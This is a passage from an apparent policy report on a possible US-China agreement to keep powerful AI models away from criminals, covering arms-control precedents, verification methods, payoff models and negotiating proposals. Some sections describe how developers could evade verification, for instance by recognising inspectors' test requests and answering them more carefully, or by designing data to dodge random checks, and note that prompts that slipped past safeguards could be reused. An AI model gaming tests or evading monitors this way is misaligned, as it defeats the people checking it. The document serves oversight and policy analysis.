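The closest precedent for what Bessent promised is the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin announced in July 2006. *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, a history by the American nuclear-security non-profit NTI, records that 13 countries, including China, adopted the initiative's principles in Morocco that October. China has therefore joined an American-led effort of this kind before.

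The members promised to account for nuclear material, protect civilian nuclear sites, detect smuggling, deny terrorists money and refuge, and share information. The Arms Control Association quotes a condition that these actions be "consistent with national legal authorities and obligations", which left each government to decide what its own laws allowed.

Much of the work of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism consisted of exercises. In 2008 Kazakhstan and eight other states rehearsed their response to terrorists seizing a nuclear facility near Almaty. In 2012 Russia hosted an exercise on detecting nuclear material. The White House's *United States Participation in the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism* counted 86 partner countries by 2016. NTI's 2019 fact sheet, *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, called the initiative a rare example of successful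 American-Russian collaboration in this century.

These figures measure activity. They don't show that terrorists found it harder to get nuclear material, which would be difficult to prove. The initiative also depended on its two leaders. It paused all official meetings in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, although the danger of nuclear terrorism remained.

American and Chinese officials could copy the exercises without showing each other a model. They might rehearse what each would do if a gang used an open-weight model against hospitals in both countries, and find out in advance whom to call. Border guards can detect some smuggled nuclear material with radiation monitors, but no similar tool exists for detecting a downloaded file.

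### Reducing the risk of accidents between rivals

Letters between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as backup. The agreement required each side to keep its end working but did not require either to send messages.

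The hotline carried its first substantive message almost four years later, on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The two leaders exchanged 20 messages over the next six days, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The United States used the line to explain its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, according to the Federation of American Scientists. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 would carry the same kind of message.

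The United States wanted to reserve the hotline for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, found that Moscow used it much more broadly because it gave the line no special diplomatic status. They concluded that the hotline was a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, and that it worked less well when ordinary diplomacy could not keep up with it. An AI channel could have the same trouble if a warning arrived in minutes but the officials who had to respond needed days to find an expert.

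American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea, and some ships collided. To stop this, the two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which they signed in Moscow in May 1972. It required ships and aircraft to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, avoid manoeuvres in busy sea lanes and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. The agreement needed no inspectors because crews could see breaches themselves. The affected navy complained to the other side's naval attaché, and delegations discussed the year's incidents at an annual meeting.

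Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, writes that incidents fell "substantially" in the agreement's first ten years but gives no count. Bogart's *Book Review* (2018), which reviews Winkler's book on the subject, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between American forces and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, or about seven a year. Without a comparable figure for the 1960s, these numbers can't show how much the agreement achieved.

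The survival of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement is better evidence. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the agreement's rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, but a Pentagon legal adviser argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and it went ahead (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

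The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese recovery effort. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. That year Navy Secretary John Lehman said American pilots had also changed how they flew alongside Soviet bombers because the Soviets had objected. The agreement did not prevent every clash. In 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. But delegations were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

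Both navies were at risk because each operated close to the other's ships. An American delegate thought the Soviet navy also valued dealing directly with the US Navy because this set it apart from the other Soviet services. Chinese institutes that test AI might value regular meetings with American testers for a similar reason.

The United States tried the same approach with China in 1998, with a maritime agreement that included annual talks. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations. The text also left out the signals that American and Soviet ships had used to tell each other what they were doing. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*,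 published by UNCLOS Debate, presents an argument against copying the 1972 agreement more fully. The reasons given include that the Soviet navy operated worldwide, that China has broken earlier promises in the South China Sea, and that international rules on collisions already exist.

An annual review of past incidents is probably the easiest part of this history to copy for AI. Officials would have cases to discuss, since OpenAI's models entered an Australian government system in June 2026. But responsibility may be harder to establish than it is with a warship, which flies a flag and has a captain under orders. The victim of an intrusion by an AI agent may not know which company's model it was or whether anyone intended the intrusion.

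### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its almost 190 parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The convention bans a purpose rather than particular equipment, because the tanks and microbes used to make a vaccine can also serve a weapons programme. It has no inspectors, and a state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

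The Soviet Union, one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary governments, expanded its secret weapons programme soon after signing. It came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Foreign governments had little firm evidence of the programme until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

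States then spent six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would endanger the secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies without catching determined cheats. AI developers would very likely raise both objections to foreign inspection of their laboratories.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI than the nuclear treaties are. Most biological expertise belongs to private companies and universities, dangerous work can be hidden in a small building, and the same knowledge can be used to cure people or kill them. The convention may have discouraged many countries that had little interest in these weapons anyway, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme.

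### The nuclear cuts of 1991

Unverified promises between governments have sometimes worked better. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. There was no treaty, and neither side could inspect the other.

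Bush moved quickly because of a failed coup in Moscow the month before. Thousands of small, portable weapons were scattered across the Soviet Union as it fell apart, and someone might have sold or stolen them. The cuts therefore partly resembled the effort to keep AI from non-state actors.

The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe fell from thousands to hundreds. The Soviet cuts were probably much larger, but outsiders could never count them. Estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 to 22,000 warheads. US officials have more recently put Russia's at between 1,000 and 2,000, and have accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. The reduction is impressive even if Moscow did less than it said, though it would have retired many of the weapons anyway because they were old and it lacked money.

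MacCarthy and Schonander favour parallel restraint of this kind for AI. Trump or Xi could announce a limited step, such as delaying the release of open-weight models with strong cyber abilities until outsiders had tested them, and invite the other to match it. But Bush was giving orders about weapons his government owned. Trump would need the consent of Meta or Nvidia, or a legal power to restrain them, to keep a promise about their products.

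### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The most recent precedent with China also concerned computers. For years, American officials had accused Chinese state hackers of stealing trade secrets and passing them to Chinese companies. The Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and by August 2015 the Obama administration was reportedly preparing sanctions.

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi each promised that his government would not hack into computers to steal intellectual property for the benefit of its own companies, or "knowingly support" anyone who did. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) also lists a ministerial dialogue twice a year and a hotline for problems with requests for help. The dialogue met three times before Obama left office. The agreement had no formal verification, but American companies and the security firms they hired could look for intruders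 in the companies' networks.

FireEye, one of these firms, tracked 72 hacking groups that it thought were based in China. Its 2016 report, *Redline Drawn*, counted 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives figures for three months within that period.

| Month | Active break-ins in FireEye's data | When |
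|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 | A month before the indictments |
| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before the agreement |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Eight months after the agreement |

The number had fallen by more than 40% before Obama and Xi met. It fell faster afterwards, but some of that drop came in the weeks before the summit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers still thought China seemed to be keeping its word.

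FireEye saw the agreement as one point in a longer change, for which it gave three other causes: Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain, security firms had embarrassed China by publishing details of its operations, and Washington was threatening penalties. FireEye also acknowledged that what it could see depended on who its customers were. Hackers who had stopped would be hard to tell apart in its data from those who had become better at hiding.

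Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, takes seriously the possibility that China signed because it was already moving to quieter and more sophisticated hacking. Xi may also have regarded the agreement as a personal promise to Obama that lapsed when Trump took office.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, then at the NSA, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also told The Hill that it had had "a marked effect" on Chinese behaviour, and Reuters quoted him as saying that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. China could have broken the agreement and still carried out fewer attacks than before. The agreement probably helped for a year or two, but the threat of sanctions gave China a reason to sign it, and the evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of the agreement from that of the threat.

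The wording left room for argument. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* explains that the wording allowed theft of intellectual property for any purpose other than commercial advantage, and that neither government wanted to give up such theft. A Chinese agency that stole a chip design could say that the army needed it. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that this ambiguity made violations harder to establish.

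The same problem has already appeared with AI, in the American accusation that Beijing probably knew about Chinese firms' distillation. Even if distillation counts as theft, a government that knows about it has not necessarily "knowingly supported" it.

Two months after the United States and China reached their 2015 agreement, the G20, whose members include most of the world's largest economies, adopted almost identical language. Burke doubts that the G20 would have done so without that agreement. This suggests that a narrow understanding on AI could also become a model for other countries.

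### Differences that matter

The table compares nuclear weapons, the subject of most of these precedents, with frontier models.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI models | Consequence for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Each one needs scarce material and skilled work | Copying the weights costs almost nothing | Preventing the first leak matters more than counting stocks |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Each government must first bind its own companies |
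| Civilian value | None in the weapon itself, though reactors produce power | The same model writes software, teaches and helps attackers | Few countries would accept a general ban |
| Visibility of production | Large plants, detectable material and tests that sensors can pick up | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not | Outsiders can see capacity more easily than they can see what it is for |
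| Speed of change | New types take years or decades | Open-weight models follow closed ones within months | A fixed list or threshold soon goes out of date |

On most of these points, AI is closer to biology than to nuclear weapons. Microbes also copy themselves, companies own much of biotechnology, and civilian biological work can hide military work. The comparison is discouraging, given what happened to the Biological Weapons Convention.

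Controls on software have failed before because software is easy to copy. Until the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and it soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years without charging him, and had largely lifted its controls by 2000. American companies had also lobbied hard against the controls because foreign competitors were selling equivalent products, as Chinese developers now do with AI models.

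Private ownership and the speed of AI development compound each other as obstacles to arms control. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments and international organisations can write rules. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was signed more than four years after the United States first proposed it, whereas in 2026 an open-weight model for cyber work trailed the best closed models by about half a year.

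### The argument over the analogy

In their Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) argue for learning from the Cold War, when American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about ways to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States gained from safer Soviet weapons because an accident or theft could have killed Americans too. Similarly, someone could misuse a Chinese model to attack American hospitals.

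Under Knight and Singer's proposal, the two countries could discuss how to organise tests, run a laboratory study safely or filter a model's answers, without revealing the attacks that worked or how they built their models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same episode, involving permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority. RAND adds that earlier contact between experts made later cooperation possible, and warns against making China's AI more capable while helping to make it safer.

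Sharing the idea of a lock for a bomb carries less risk than sharing advice on testing AI, because a lock makes the bomb safer without making it more destructive. A method for finding dangerous abilities in a model could also help a developer strengthen them, so Knight and Singer's distinction between a test's organisation and its content might be hard to maintain.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that restraint can improve relations between rivals. It disputes the criticism, often made, that rivals can only agree on arms control when relations are so good that they no longer need it. The annual naval meetings are good evidence for the paper's view, but the pause in the nuclear terrorism initiative shows that cooperation can also collapse when relations do.

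Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison because arms control depends on counting and limiting weapons, and AI is a general-purpose technology with nothing comparable to count. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference. Dodge and Hochberg think China intends to cheat, and that any limits would mainly restrain the United States because American courts enforce treaties. They also argue that China, which is behind, would gain from slowing the leader.

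Their own precedent is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. Some of the equipment and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes, as in India. Dodge and Hochberg fear that a Chinese-led body for AI cooperation would spread American knowledge in the same way. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument.)

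History partly supports their view. According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, no international agreement has restricted automation, although armies have used it since the Second World War. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) says that governments often enter negotiations to gain an advantage over a rival. Bessent's wish to spread American standards and China's wish to loosen chip controls both fit that description.

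But Dodge and Hochberg argue mainly against limits on AI itself, which neither government has proposed. Their objections hardly apply to a hotline, a joint exercise or a yearly discussion of accidents, none of which requires counting models. They are also inconsistent about inspection. They deny that computing power can be inspected, yet want the United States to hold China back by controlling chipmaking tools and other industrial supplies. Such controls work only if officials can find out where at least some of the equipment goes.

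The nuclear precedents apply least well to open-weight models, which are the easiest way for criminals to get powerful AI. Reactor and missile suppliers agreed to turn away particular customers, and their governments had strong military reasons to back them. Chinese developers would have to stop giving away products that win them users around the world, mainly to reduce crimes that may happen in other countries. Beijing might still agree if criminals were attacking Chinese banks and hospitals in the same way, since the Cold War agreements lasted best when the same accident threatened both sides.

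## What an agreement to restrict access would need

An agreement to keep powerful models from criminals would have to settle which models it covers, what each state must require of its developers, what information the governments share, how each verifies the other's compliance, and what happens after a breach. The United States and China have so far promised a dialogue and an incident channel, which would begin to address information sharing. Most technical research on verification concerns agreements to limit how powerful models become, and only some of it applies to agreements that limit who can use them.

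### Which models to cover

Negotiators could define the covered models by computing power, by tested ability or by name.

A limit on computing power is the easiest kind to write down. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking or limiting AI development by international agreement. Four set a ceiling on the computing used to train a model, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. This thousandfold range suggests that nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. Developers also keep getting the same abilities from less computing, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling. In an agreement about access, a ceiling could also miss dangerous models, because a small model trained for cyber work could help a criminal more than a much larger general one.

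Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly. The two governments might agree to cover any model that can turn a published software fix into a working attack without help. Each would then have to run the same test and trust the other's results, which is difficult while the American cyber benchmark is classified. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a government could prove a model scored below a limit and still not know whether that limit was low enough to keep people safe.

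A list of named models would avoid the measurement problem. Officials could draw one up quickly, but they would have to negotiate again after every important release.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that restricting AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may be the easiest place to start, because neither the US nor China wants third parties to have such help. Both countries also have existing work to compare. China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a framework in September 2025 that grades AI risks and lists misuse for such weapons among them. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic to develop filters for nuclear requests. Talks about cyber abilities would be harder because of American accusations of Chinese hacking. But Bessent promised a protocol in May because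 of a cyber model, and an agreement that left cyber out would not cover the misuse that is already happening.

### What each state would require of its developers

Each duty comes in a looser and a stricter version.

| Duty | Looser version | Stricter version | Main difficulty of the stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | Each developer sets its own standard | A common standard, with inspections | Foreign inspectors would learn where the defences are |
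| Check identities | Developers check customers of their strongest models | Companies that rent out computing power check customers too | Criminals can rent in a third country or buy their own hardware |
| Test before open release | Notice and a waiting period | The government can forbid publication | Washington has no such power, and Beijing would be restraining its own industry |

The security of model weights is hard to check from outside. But Baker and colleagues point out that staff would know whether most employees follow security rules that affect their daily work, so a whistleblower programme could reveal a developer that ignored those rules. It would be less likely to reveal a flaw that only a few engineers understood.

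Identity checks by developers don't restrict access to a model that anyone can download, but checks by cloud companies might, because many users of a large model have to rent the hardware to run it. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such checks.

For biological threats, a state could restrict access to laboratory equipment as well as to the model. Michael O'Hanlon, in Brookings' collection of American and Chinese essays, favours screening people who want advanced tools for making DNA. Such screening works whichever model wrote the instructions. There is no equivalent check for cyberattacks, because the attacker needs little besides a computer and a connection.

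The testing duty would have the most effect because it applies before a model is released, and a release cannot be reversed. It would also require the most new law, and Congress would probably have to pass a statute. China already requires developers to submit security assessments for the AI services they offer, but it might need a separate rule for models published for anyone to download.

### What the governments would tell each other

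Kyle Chan proposes in the Brookings collection that the two countries share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including what they attempted, examples of their prompts and the models' answers, patterns in their behaviour and suspects. Otherwise, a group that Anthropic bans could start again with Z.ai. Chan notes that the countries have cooperated before, to a limited degree, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

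Sharing everything on that list would be risky. A prompt that got past a safeguard could be reused, and either government might add people to a list of suspects for political reasons. Sharing patterns of behaviour without names would be safer and would still help developers recognise an attack.

Advance notice of open releases would probably be more useful than any of this. If Beijing told Washington 60 days before a Chinese developer published a model with strong cyber abilities, American software makers could release patches faster, and Chinese software makers would benefit from the same notice about American models. Defenders would need test results as well as the model's name and release date, but competitors would also want those results. Beijing might reasonably fear that Washington would use the 60 days to threaten the developer with sanctions.

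Chan also wants a hotline for attacks that criminals disguise as the other government's work. A quick denial could help, but a guilty government would also deny responsibility, so the denial would need supporting evidence.

### What one state can check about the other

Arms inspectors usually measure something physical. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The paper finds no comparable way to detect harm from an AI system in advance. The table shows what inspectors could learn about AI with methods now available or under study.

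| Question | Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a developer published a restricted model? | Download the weights and test them | Usable now | The answer comes after the release |
| Does a hosted model have the promised safeguards? | Open accounts and send test requests | Usable now | The developer may recognise the testers |
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite images, permits, sales records | Usable above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
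| What did a data centre train? | Chip logs, network taps, power sensors, repeated samples of the work | Mostly proposed | Much of the equipment does not exist yet |
| Do staff know of a breach? | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable with little preparation | A handful of loyal people can keep a secret |
| Has anyone copied the weights? | Encrypted weights that only approved chips can unlock | Proposed | Chips that both states trust |

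Published weights are the easiest to check. Inspectors can download them, run them on their own machines and repeat a test as often as they like, without asking the developer or revealing what they are looking for. If somebody posts the weights anonymously, inspectors can still find out what the model can do, but they may struggle to prove who released it.

A hosted model is harder to check. Baker and colleagues list three limits on testing a public product. Inspectors would not see versions that the developer keeps for private use. A dishonest developer could recognise test requests by their wording or internet address and answer them more carefully than other requests. Inspectors may also find that a safeguard fails without being able to tell from the test whether the developer built it badly or removed it on purpose.

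**Data centres.** Large sites can be identified by their cooling equipment. A site with about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an experiment in which a program found every site above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

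Epoch AI used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Those numbers matter a great deal for an agreement about training but much less for one about access. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, so a gang could run it on three H100s. The smallest site that satellites reliably find is more than 3,000 times larger.

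Inspectors who know where a data centre is still have to find out what it is used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think that current science is too weak to identify dangerous development directly. They would rule out computers that could not support a large training run, then check the rest for any large training runs. This approach suits a ban on such runs, but an access agreement would allow training, so inspectors would need to know which model each run produced.

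One proposed method works roughly like an audit of accounts:

1. The developer declares each large job and keeps records of the code, the data and the model at several stages.
2. Inspectors pick parts of the job at random and repeat them on a small group of computers that both states have secured.
3. Power meters and other sensors estimate how much work the whole data centre did. If the declared jobs add up to less, the developer has left something out.

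Baker and colleagues describe several unsolved problems. A developer might design data to evade the random checks. Estimates from power use have a margin of error and could miss a small job. Someone also has to make the sensors and build the secured computers. Even if the system worked perfectly, a government would learn only that a powerful model existed, but this could be a valuable warning before the developer released it.

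Theft and secret transfer of model weights are the hardest to detect, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Baker and colleagues think two approaches might eventually work. Chips could hold the weights in encrypted form and unlock them only for approved uses, or network devices could record all traffic between chips. Some chips already have basic security features of this kind. But China would have to trust chips designed by American companies or find a way to inspect them, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Neither approach would help with copies made before it was in place.

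Until then, governments would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, which need no new technology. These could probably expose a breach that involved hundreds of staff, but they might miss the copying of a file, which may take only one person.

Baker and colleagues observe that a cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would notice 99% of forbidden publications but only 5% of secret transfers, a government determined to cheat faces a 5% chance of being caught. Developers and governments would cheat for different reasons, however, and the breach with the strongest commercial motive is also the easiest to detect. A developer publishes weights to win users, which it can't do secretly. A government that secretly gave a model to criminals would win no users and might become their next victim.

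### How much checking would be enough

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to restrict access to their strongest models. Restricting access lowers a state's payoff by 2. Misuse lowers each state's payoff by 10 if neither restricts access, by 1 if both do, and by 9 if only one does, because criminals switch to the other state's models. These numbers are illustrative. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

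| | B restricts | B releases freely |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | −3, −3 | −11, −9 |
| A releases freely | −9, −11 | −10, −10 |

Mutual restraint is stable because a state that abandoned it would lose 9 instead of 3. Mutual inaction is also stable, because a state that restricted access alone would lose 11 instead of 10. Each state may therefore wait indefinitely for the other to act, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. But a state does better by restricting access if it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other will do the same.

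Now add a temptation. Let *g* be what a state gains by releasing freely while the other restricts, for example by winning the users that the other's developers turned away. The confidence it needs becomes:

Minimum confidence = 1 ÷ (7 − *g*)

If *g* is 5, restricting access makes sense for a state only if it sees at least an even chance that the other will do the same. If *g* is 6, it needs to be certain. Above 6, releasing freely is better whatever the other does. If *g* is 8, for instance, a state loses 1 by releasing while the other restricts, but 3 if both restrict. Both states therefore release, and each loses 10.

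Verification can change this. Assume that B also stops restricting access if it catches A cheating, and that A then loses 10. A loses 1 if it cheats undetected and 3 if it complies. On average, A does better to comply if the chance of detection is above two in nine, or about 22%.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development between two rival countries, uses different payoffs and arrives at about 32%. Both figures, which are lower than many people would guess, describe what it takes to make cheating unattractive, a weaker standard than stopping it. In Gan's example, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Gan also stresses that each country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from cooperation. In the game above, that limit is 7 for each state.

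Side payments are another way to deal with temptation. Suppose only B has a *g* of 8. If A pays B 3 for as long as B restricts access, B breaks even by complying and would lose 1 by cheating. A loses 6, but it would lose 9 if it stopped both paying B and restricting access itself.

The obvious incentive to offer China would be better chips, but MacCarthy and Schonander reject that trade outright. Another would be hosted access to American models for Chinese hospitals and banks, but they quote Triolo, who calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. China would also want proof that it was getting the promised model and not a weaker one. Baker and colleagues think their methods could eventually provide that proof. Any incentive also gives the recipient a reason to exaggerate how tempted it is.

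Neither verification nor payment for mutual restraint removes the deadlock in which each state waits for the other to go first. Gan finds the same in the pause model, where mutual racing remains a stable outcome even with good monitoring. The states would still need to start together, or one would need to start alone.

### What follows a breach

The 22% figure depends on the cheater losing its whole gain after detection. That is optimistic for open weights, because users who have built products on a model will not drop it when a rival publishes another. If the cheater keeps an amount *k* of its gain of 8, the chance of detection has to exceed 2 ÷ (9 − *k*). If it keeps half, the chance has to exceed 40%. If it keeps more than 7, even certain detection won't deter it.

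Gan's answer to a breach is to restart development, which lets the wronged state recover its position. Ending an access agreement recovers much less. The wronged state can publish its own models, but the other state's model stays in circulation, and criminals then have two to choose from. In the game, the wronged state saves 2 by no longer restricting access but suffers 1 more from misuse, so the threat to end the agreement might not convince anyone because carrying it out gains only 1.

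Negotiators could choose from several other responses:

- Consultation within a few days, with the records of the release. It is cheap and could sort out honest mistakes, but it does little to deter a deliberate breach.
- Penalties in trade or chip exports. They would hurt more, though either government could then use an AI dispute as an excuse for a trade measure it wanted anyway.
- A duty to limit the damage. The state in breach would order its developer to take down the weights, warn software makers and share its test results. Copies would remain, but defenders would lose less time.

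The agreement would also have to distinguish a developer's breach from its government's. If a company published a restricted model against its government's orders, the government should have to investigate and penalize the company, and should be in breach only if it failed to do so. Otherwise officials would have a reason to deny that anything had happened. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat obstructing inspectors as a violation in itself, so the other side would not need to prove the reason for it.

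Any such agreement weakens over time. In Gan's main example, a country has 12 months to respond to secret cheating at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years, because computing power keeps growing while development is paused. Cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the period to nearly 32 months.

An access agreement would become less useful once developers everywhere could build a model with the restricted ability. The two states would still bear the burden of restricting it but would prevent very little misuse. Restrictions that expired after, say, six months unless both governments renewed them would therefore work better than permanent ones. They would also harm Chinese developers less, since a delayed model can still attract users.

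### Proposals for the dialogue

The public proposals differ largely over how much each government should ask of the other. MacCarthy and Schonander ask for the least. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing a few risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and dangerous errors in critical infrastructure. Neither government would make concessions in return for action by the other. MacCarthy and Schonander also suggest working together on the security of open-weight models, which they consider an unsolved technical problem, and accept that limits on releases might follow once trust has grown.

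Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, calls for "parallel" discussions and actions. Each government would adopt the safety measures it thought worthwhile, whatever the other did. This is realistic for measures that require a government to give up little. In the game, a state would restrict alone if it gave up less than 1 by doing so, and better testing may well qualify. Holding back a popular open-weight model probably doesn't, so parallel action would be less likely to produce the measure that matters most here.

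Triolo wants a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, military escalation, stolen models and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase can deliver. The crisis mechanism would be useful even if every restriction failed, because it would help contain an attack. The red lines need definitions that both governments can apply, and even if they agreed to ban "model theft", officials would still have no good way to detect it.

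Chris McGuire would go furthest by pairing constraints on both countries, which would be lighter for the United States, with tighter export controls that keep the American lead as large as possible. He sees no contradiction between the two, and he agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the talks themselves should exclude export controls. An American government is more likely to accept limits if it feels secure in its lead. It is less clear why Beijing would accept them. When Dario Amodei combined chip restrictions with a call for cooperation in September, China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

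Two other forecasts fall between these positions. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to take at least one or two years to develop, with technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight and a few narrow measures to build confidence. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was unnecessary, since the leaders only had to acknowledge the risks to make room for cooperation.

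The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander describe is worthwhile and could produce the shared tests that any later restriction would need, but it would not by itself stop any criminal from obtaining a model. The smallest agreement that might do so would cover open-weight models that score above an agreed level on cyber or biological tests. It would require notice, outside testing and a delay of a few months before publication. Inspectors could check the published weights with existing methods. The agreement would not cover theft, secret transfer or activity inside data centres, which no government can yet verify with confidence.

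### Whether two states are enough

American and Chinese companies make the vast majority of the strongest models, as Chan notes, so an agreement between their governments would cover most of the supply at first. But a single developer elsewhere could make it fail. Suppose a company in a third country publishes an equivalent model, and each state loses 8.5 to misuse even when both restrict access. Each then loses 10.5 in total, slightly more than if neither had restricted access.

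Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient". Zheng proposes that they first agree on red lines and then promote them in regional and global forums, with a United Nations framework that spells out each state's duty to prevent misuse. Qi Haotian adds that many poorer countries face the same attacks with much less capacity to regulate or respond, so the two powers should help them build it. This help would also give those countries something in return for restrictions on models they use.

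Beijing prefers to work through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, after China had published a governance initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025. The organisation could bring in many countries that use Chinese models. But its founding members include no major Western democracy, and Washington is unlikely to let a body based in Shanghai decide which American models are too dangerous to publish. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both this organisation and an American-led coalition discussed at the G7 separate from the bilateral talks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in 2024 to share testing methods, did not initially include China. Sandia National Laboratories suggests that Washington work with Britain and Japan if the talks with China stall, which might produce good standards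 but would not affect Chinese releases.

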